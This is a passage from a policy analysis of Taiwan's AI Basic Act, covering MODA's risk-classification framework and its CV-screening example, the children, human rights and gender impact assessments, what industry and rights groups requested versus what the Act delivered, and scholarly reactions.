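3. **Assess them.** MODA's examples of serious harm to fundamental rights include systematic unequal treatment in recruitment. The ministry cannot answer that discrimination is already illegal, or that a recruiter makes the final choice, because safeguards do not count yet. It would most likely find the program high-risk. A simpler tool that only checks whether applicants have attached a required licence might get a different answer.
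4. **Respond.** Now the ministry can count the laws on employment services, gender equality at work and personal data. They probably cover the risk only in part, because an applicant who never learns the reason for a rejection can hardly prove discrimination. The ministry might require employers to tell applicants about the program, have a person review rejections and keep logs. It might also require developers to test for bias before selling it. Warnings and rules on liability would be compulsory.

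MODA's gender assessment suggests why a bias test alone would not be enough. The experts it drew on traced bias in CV screening to training data that represents men and women unequally and to flawed measures of what makes a good candidate. They doubted that any single technical fix could remove both. Even a program trained on CVs balanced between men and women could learn to mark down people who took parental leave if past managers rewarded unbroken careers.

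A ban would be unlikely, since review and testing can reduce the risk. Nothing would change for employers until the ministry issued a rule based on a statute.

### When a ministry must impose a ban

Article 16 requires authorities to restrict or prohibit, in accordance with the law, uses that cause the harms listed in Article 5. The framework adds a condition that is not in the Act: the authority must conclude that current technology cannot effectively manage or reduce the risk.

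Article 16 already lets authorities restrict a use instead of banning it, and a restriction can be as mild as requiring a software update. This weakens the argument that the condition is needed to prevent excessive bans on products that an update could fix, even though the harms in Article 5 are so broad that many ordinary products will cause one of them at some point.

The condition causes the most difficulty when a fix exists but the company does not use it. For example, filters could block many of the images made by an app that turns photos of classmates into fake nudes. A ministry that follows the framework closely might therefore decide that the app does not meet the test for a restriction or ban, even if it has no filter. The ministry could still require a review before launch, but only if another law gives it that power. Amendments to four laws in 2023 created a legal basis for reporting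 and removing such images, which helps victims but leaves the app available. Because administrative rules cannot contradict a statute, a ministry would be legally safer if it followed Article 16 and treated MODA's extra condition as guidance.

Authorities must also weigh the drawbacks of not adopting AI, such as missed opportunities and weaker services. This is reasonable, because a hospital that rejects a good diagnostic tool may miss cancers, which an assessment of the tool's errors alone would leave out. But MODA gives no method for estimating these drawbacks, and companies that want to sell a system will usually have more figures to offer than the people it might harm. The form has a separate question on whether each new measure could hold back AI innovation. The drawbacks of not adopting AI belong to the fourth step, so they should not affect whether a use counts as high-risk.

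The EU's AI Act, which 林勤富 (2025) describes as the world's first comprehensive statute regulating AI, leaves less to regulators than Taiwan's does. It bans certain practices and lists high-risk uses in an annex. These include software that filters job applications or evaluates candidates, which in Taiwan becomes high-risk only if a sector authority classifies it that way. The EU act imposes duties directly on the companies that develop and deploy high-risk systems.

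Taiwan's approach lets a ministry look at how its own sector uses a system, and lets MODA add a risk type without waiting for parliament. But applicants depend on the labour ministry to act, and a developer cannot look up in the law whether its product is high-risk. The EU has only a short lead, because its duties for high-risk systems will not apply until December 2027, as the National Law Review reported in July 2026. Taiwan's ministries have to finish revising their rules about a month later.

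### The three impact assessments

When the legislature passed the Act, it also adopted an accompanying resolution instructing the Ministry of Digital Affairs (MODA), the NSTC, the education and health ministries and other agencies to assess the impact of AI on children, human rights and gender and publish the results within three months. MODA's *AI Impact Assessment* gives the release date as 22 March 2026, a day before the deadline, but the timetable in the reports lists 20 March.

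All three assessments used the same method. MODA described 18 risk scenarios for each subject and asked experts and officials to score each one from 1 to 5 for how likely it was in Taiwan, and again for how much damage it would do. Multiplying the two gives a risk score of up to 25. MODA received 38 valid responses and held expert meetings on 9 February. The highest scores were as follows.

| Rank | Children | Human rights | Gender |
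|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Deepfakes for fraud or sexual extortion (18.62) | Easier cyberattacks (19.11) | Deepfakes (19.52) |
| 2 | Algorithms that push certain content (18.06) | Illegal or harmful content (18.96) | AI messages for harassment and fraud (18.06) |
| 3 | Unsuitable content (17.22) | Deepfakes for impersonation (18.60) | Content involving gender-based violence (18.02) |

The Central News Agency pointed out that deepfakes rank in the top three each time. CV screening without human review ranked seventh on the gender list, with 14.95.

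In their comments on the human rights assessment, experts cited the Dutch childcare benefits scandal and Danish welfare checks as cases in which biased algorithms could disadvantage migrant or low-income families. They also observed that officials who formally make the final decision may in practice treat an algorithm's flag as the verdict. That is a good reason to be sceptical when a ministry lists "human review" as a safeguard in the fourth step.

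The children's assessment cites a 2025 survey by the Child Welfare League Foundation of teenagers who had sought help for psychological distress. Of these, 46.5% tended to turn to generative AI to talk about their feelings, compared with 41.1% who went to school counsellors and 30.4% who went to mental health professionals. Experts called for complaint channels in almost every scenario that concerned children. They also suggested that platforms could switch off personalised recommendations for minors by default.

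The scores deserve little weight. They reflect the opinions of a few dozen people, and MODA acknowledges that it had no time to hear properly from those directly affected, such as children and their carers. It drafted the reports in four days, and the rush led to at least one mistake. The human rights report says AI manipulation scored higher for impact than for likelihood, but its table gives 3.67 for impact and 4.14 for likelihood.

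MODA also stresses that the experts' proposals are not government policy. It is considering a permanent mechanism to repeat the assessments regularly, which it says could involve more of the people affected.

### High-risk findings so far

MODA states that the impact assessment scores only help rank concerns and do not assign a risk level or show that regulation is necessary. The assessments therefore do not count as high-risk findings. The framework does not classify any actual application, and MODA notes that the framework's examples of serious harm do not describe real situations in Taiwan.

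It is unclear whether any sector authority has named a high-risk application. Tseng and Cheng mention none in their account of the framework. The framework does not require authorities to publish their completed forms, so a ministry could have made a finding without announcing it. The public might then learn of it only when a warning appeared on a product.

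## What industry and rights groups asked for and what the Act gave them

Most groups that commented on the 2024 draft saw it as a statement of policy with few binding rules. Industry groups generally welcomed that, and rights groups objected to it. It is unclear whether any submission led to a change in the text. Some of the changes the groups wanted came through the cabinet bill or legislators' rival bills, whose drafters may have had other reasons for them.

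### Industry

The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) largely supported the draft. CCIA (2024) argued that AI has so many uses and develops so fast that detailed rules would soon be out of date. It wanted MODA's risk classes to fit existing sector rules and international standards. It cited self-driving cars as a warning, saying the EU's AI Act treats them as high-risk although another EU regulation already sets a safety test for them.

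The Asia Securities Industry and Financial Markets Association (ASIFMA) represents more than 160 firms, including banks and asset managers. ASIFMA (2024) proposed that the NSTC publish the factors that can make a use high-risk and let each business classify its own uses, because a fixed list would become outdated. It also opposed a blanket requirement for human review, since some systems may eventually work better without it.

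The American Chamber of Commerce in Taiwan was more critical. According to its *Approaching Smarter AI Regulations*, companies that only use AI could not tell from the draft which rules would apply to them. The chamber's committees wanted the NSTC to coordinate regulation so that agencies would not contradict one another. The Asia Internet Coalition also submitted *AIC Comments to the public consultation on the draft Basic Law*.

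These are all international or foreign business groups. It is unclear whether any Taiwanese company, trade body or union filed comments.

| Request | Who asked | Result in the Act |
|---|---|---|
| Flexible rules based on risk | CCIA, AmCham Taiwan | Met in Article 16; the draft already took this approach |
| Test environments for AI | ASIFMA supported the draft's clause | Met in Article 11 |
| The NSTC as coordinator | AmCham Taiwan | Met in Article 2, though MODA keeps the risk framework |
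| Protection for source code, model weights and data inputs | CCIA | Partly met: Article 4 now calls for respect for trade secrets |
| Separate responsibilities for developers and deployers | CCIA, ASIFMA, AmCham Taiwan | Partly met: Article 17 tells the government to clarify liability, for high-risk applications only |
| A clearer definition of AI, or the OECD's | AmCham Taiwan, ASIFMA | Refused: Article 3 keeps nearly the same wording |
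| Businesses classify their own risks | ASIFMA | Refused: Article 5 leaves high-risk findings to sector authorities |
| No verification tools for AI-written text | CCIA | Refused: Article 5 makes no exception for text |
| Access to data and computing across borders | CCIA | Refused: Article 13 does not mention it |

The draft already gave industry what it wanted most. Tseng and Huang noted in 2024 that it contained no specific regulatory requirements for AI, and Li and Hsiung, in *AI Watch*, find that the Act imposes no obligations on the private sector. ASIFMA also got some of what it wanted on human review, though its request may not have been the reason. The Act drops the draft's article on making AI decisions easier for people to control, and Article 4 requires only that AI allow human oversight.

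Most of the proposed edits to the principles failed. CCIA and ASIFMA both wanted the government to "mitigate" the risk of data leaks, since nobody can avoid it entirely, and to minimise data use only where appropriate. ASIFMA argued for the second change on the grounds that fairness tests may need extra data. A bank, for example, can hardly check whether its lending model disadvantages women without knowing which applicants are women. But data minimisation normally allows whatever data a legitimate purpose requires, so the exception seems less necessary than ASIFMA suggests.

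Both groups also wanted the fairness principle to cover only "unjustified" discrimination, so that companies could still favour disadvantaged groups. Article 4 does not include the word. Not getting these changes probably affects companies little for now, because the principles apply to the government.

An AmCham member from an international technology company told Bergström and Myslinski that the draft focused too heavily on regulating AI by country of origin (*Explaining Taiwan's AI Basic Act*). No article of the Act regulates AI by origin, but a ministry could still restrict a foreign system on national security grounds if another law gave it the power.

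### Rights groups

Access Now, an international digital rights organisation, supported the seven principles and the articles on data protection and the government's own use of AI, but wanted much more. Its *Submission of initial inputs on preview of the draft* (2024) asked the government to define risk as risk to human rights, keep a public register of at least the AI systems that public authorities use, and prohibit any system whose risks cannot be sufficiently reduced. It considered some uses unfixable, including remote biometric identification and software that claims to detect a person's gender.

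The Taiwan Association for Human Rights was concerned about AI that the government was already using or developing. In *The Fundamental Law of Artificial Intelligence is a castle in the air*, it mentioned three cases: the judiciary's plan to draft criminal rulings with generative AI, a justice ministry system that predicts reoffending, and a diabetes project between the health insurance agency and Google. The association complained that the draft gave agencies no procedures for such projects and did not explain how it related to existing law.

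The Judicial Reform Foundation, a Taiwanese legal advocacy group, supported having a law but thought this draft lacked the basic elements. It compared the draft to a train that can accelerate but has no brakes. It pointed out that the draft gave people no rights, unlike Taiwan's basic acts on education and Indigenous peoples. The draft also set no deadline for revising other laws, while the basic acts on communications, Indigenous peoples and the ocean set deadlines of two or three years.

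| Request | Who asked | Result in the Act |
|---|---|---|
| A named lead authority | Judicial Reform Foundation | Met in Article 2 |
| A deadline for revising other laws | Judicial Reform Foundation | Met in Article 18: two years |
| Sector authorities must write risk rules, where the draft said they "may" | Judicial Reform Foundation | Partly met: Article 16 requires rules as risk management needs them |
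| Clear limits on the research exemption | Judicial Reform Foundation | Partly met: Article 17 ends it at real-world testing but does not define research |
| Bans on specific uses | Judicial Reform Foundation, Access Now | Partly met: Article 16 provides for restrictions or bans under other laws but names no technology |
| Human rights impact assessments | Access Now | Partly met: Article 19 requires agencies to assess risks, but not specifically to rights |
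| Remedies for people harmed | Access Now, Taiwan Association for Human Rights | Partly met: Article 17 requires a remedy, compensation or insurance scheme for high-risk applications |
| Rights that people can assert | Judicial Reform Foundation | Refused |
| A public register of AI systems | Access Now | Refused |
| Sanctions | Access Now | Refused |

Rights groups therefore got much of what they wanted on how government is organized to oversee AI, but little on what individuals can do. Someone who suspects that an agency's software treated them unfairly now knows which ministry must review its rules and by when, but the Act still gives them no right to learn that the agency used AI.

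Access Now's proposed ban resembles MODA's later condition that a ministry may ban a use only if its risk can't be managed, but Access Now would also require safeguards. A company that could add a filter to a harmful app, for example, would have to do so.

Industry and rights groups wanted opposite changes to the draft's clause promoting the reuse of "non-sensitive" data. ASIFMA wanted to remove the "non-sensitive" limit, partly because the term has no standard meaning. The Taiwan Association for Human Rights thought the clause already allowed too much, because it read "sensitive" as covering only a few categories, such as medical and criminal records. Article 4 of the Act keeps the limit and adds that reuse must respect the constitutional right to privacy, which is closer to what the rights group wanted.

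### The clause that gives new technology priority

The Taiwan Association for Human Rights made its most specific objection to Article 5 of the draft, which set out how the government should interpret laws that affect AI. The NSTC's explanatory note, which ASIFMA reproduced in its submission, cited a similar article in the basic act on communications as a model. The Act includes a revised version of the clause in the first paragraph of Article 11, with wording from two KMT legislators' bills.

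| | 2024 draft, Article 5 | The Act, Article 11 |
|---|---|---|
| When it applies | Whenever someone interprets or applies the relevant laws | When the relevant laws conflict with other laws |
| Condition | The result must be consistent with the basic principles | The result must be consistent with the basic principles |
| Effect | The law "should not hinder the provision of new technology and services" | Promoting the provision of new technology and services has priority |

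The association feared the draft clause could place the Act above the Personal Data Protection Act, financial supervision and the law on medical devices. Almost any safety rule hinders a new product, if only by delaying it. According to Bergström and Myslinski, the NSTC replied that the draft did not let developers ignore existing rules on data, finance or medicine.

The final clause is narrower than the draft's but stronger where it applies. The draft would have influenced every interpretation, including the many cases in which no laws conflict, but it did not say what should happen if a law clearly stood in the way. The Act gives priority to new technology in that situation. The condition about the principles was already in the draft, so it is not a concession to critics. The new wording is therefore worse on the association's main worry, that AI could override existing legal protections,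 and the association's request to clarify how the Act relates to those laws went largely unmet.

The MediaLaws essay *Taiwan's AI Basic Act* (2026) describes Article 11 as a "statutory hierarchy" that favours innovation. This probably overstates Article 11's force because, as 章 explains, a basic act does not outrank more specific statutes.

If the health ministry issued a rule that let hospitals train AI on patient records in a way the Personal Data Protection Act forbids, the rule would be invalid to the extent that it contradicted that statute, so hospitals could not safely rely on Article 11. The training would also have to satisfy the privacy principle.

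The clause matters more when two administrative rules conflict or a statute can be read two ways. For example, one rule might require a doctor to write a report, while a newer one accepts a report drafted by software and signed by a doctor. Article 11 favours the second if the principles are met. The agency that decides whether the principles are met may also be the one that wants to promote the technology, so rights groups have good reason to remain concerned.

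CCIA wanted risk classes that would not supersede existing sector rules, and ASIFMA, commenting on draft Article 5, said regulators should try to update existing frameworks before writing new standards. Neither group asked for new technology to take priority. Companies can plan around a known rule more easily than a general preference whose effect they would have to test in court.

### Reactions to the bill and the Act

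The Judicial Reform Foundation repeated its main criticism in 2025, while the party caucuses were negotiating over the bill. Its *Is Anyone There?* argued that the law should at least give people enforceable rights and prohibit certain uses of AI. It listed six rights: to be informed, to get an explanation of an automated decision, to opt out of such decisions, to equality, to an effective remedy and to take part in making policy. Without these rights, it warned, people would be at the mercy of opaque systems that repeat the injustices in their training data.

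The Act grants none of these rights. After it passed, the Judicial Reform Foundation called it an "industry development white paper", according to MediaLaws, and noted that the basic act on education grants four rights and the basic act on Indigenous peoples grants two. The comparison is a persuasive answer to the argument that rights don't belong in a basic act. Even if the Act had included a right to an explanation, another law would still have to settle who must explain what, and how soon. The foundation is now campaigning for legislation on the rights to be informed, to an explanation and to human review.

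Taiwan's National Human Rights Commission, a state body under the Control Yuan, raised similar concerns in December 2025, just after the Act passed. Its non-binding opinion to the government on AI and human rights, *臺灣人工智慧發展的人權治理意見書* (2025), welcomed the Act's initial governance structure but found no mechanism for checking whether the rules on risk, liability and remedies are carried out. It also criticised the lack of a national sandbox system.

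The commission recommended human rights impact assessments for high-risk government systems, with participation by the people affected. It also wanted the government to collect and regularly publish cases in which AI had violated people's rights, and to adjust its rules accordingly. This would be an easy improvement, and a record of actual cases would be better evidence of which risks matter in Taiwan than the scores in MODA's impact assessments.

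According to the opinion, local industry representatives told a commission focus group that workers who could not adapt quickly enough might lose their jobs, and called for faster vocational training. Civic groups added that rural schools, unlike city schools, could not afford professional versions of AI tools. Articles 7 and 15 of the Act address education and skills, but neither guarantees funding.

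Outside scholars have been more interested in why Taiwan chose such a light law. MediaLaws calls the missing penalties and rights a deliberate choice and offers three explanations:

- Taiwan has relatively little digital regulation, and a 2022 bill modelled on the EU's Digital Services Act failed after a public outcry over free speech.
- Its governments have a long tradition of helping technology companies grow.
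- A larger role in AI could make other countries more willing to protect Taiwan, as its chip industry may already do.

These explanations are plausible, but the essay gives little direct evidence that they motivated legislators. It is easier to verify its observation that support for industry could start at once, while most protections had to wait for new rules. The main exception is Article 19, on the government's own use of AI.

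The most favourable assessment is *Taiwan’s AI Basic Act Can Be a Model for Asia* (2026), a Tech Policy Press article by Charles Mok, a research scholar at Stanford, and Chen-Tso Chu, a research fellow at Harvard. They argue that the Act reassures foreign companies that depend on Taiwan's chips, keeps compliance costs low and leaves room for more detailed regulation later. They concede that it may fall short on digital rights, and that civil society's role in making and monitoring policy is unclear.

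Chu is also secretary-general of the International AI and Law Research Foundation, which wrote its own draft of a basic act. Wang Chi-hsuan's *人工智慧倫理規範的立法* compared the ethical principles in that draft with those in the NSTC's draft and found that both differed little from the principles of other major countries.

Mok and Chu also make the law sound friendlier to developers than it is. They say new technology takes priority over conflicting laws, but don't mention that the result must satisfy the Article 4 principles or that the research exemption ends when a developer tests a system in a real environment.

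They also overlook earlier laws in the region when they claim that other Asian countries could follow Taiwan. They name Japan as the first candidate and say it has yet to legislate, but Japan passed its AI Promotion Act in May 2025, seven months before Taiwan's legislature acted. South Korea had passed its basic act in December 2024. A government in the region that wants a law without penalties could just as well copy Japan's.
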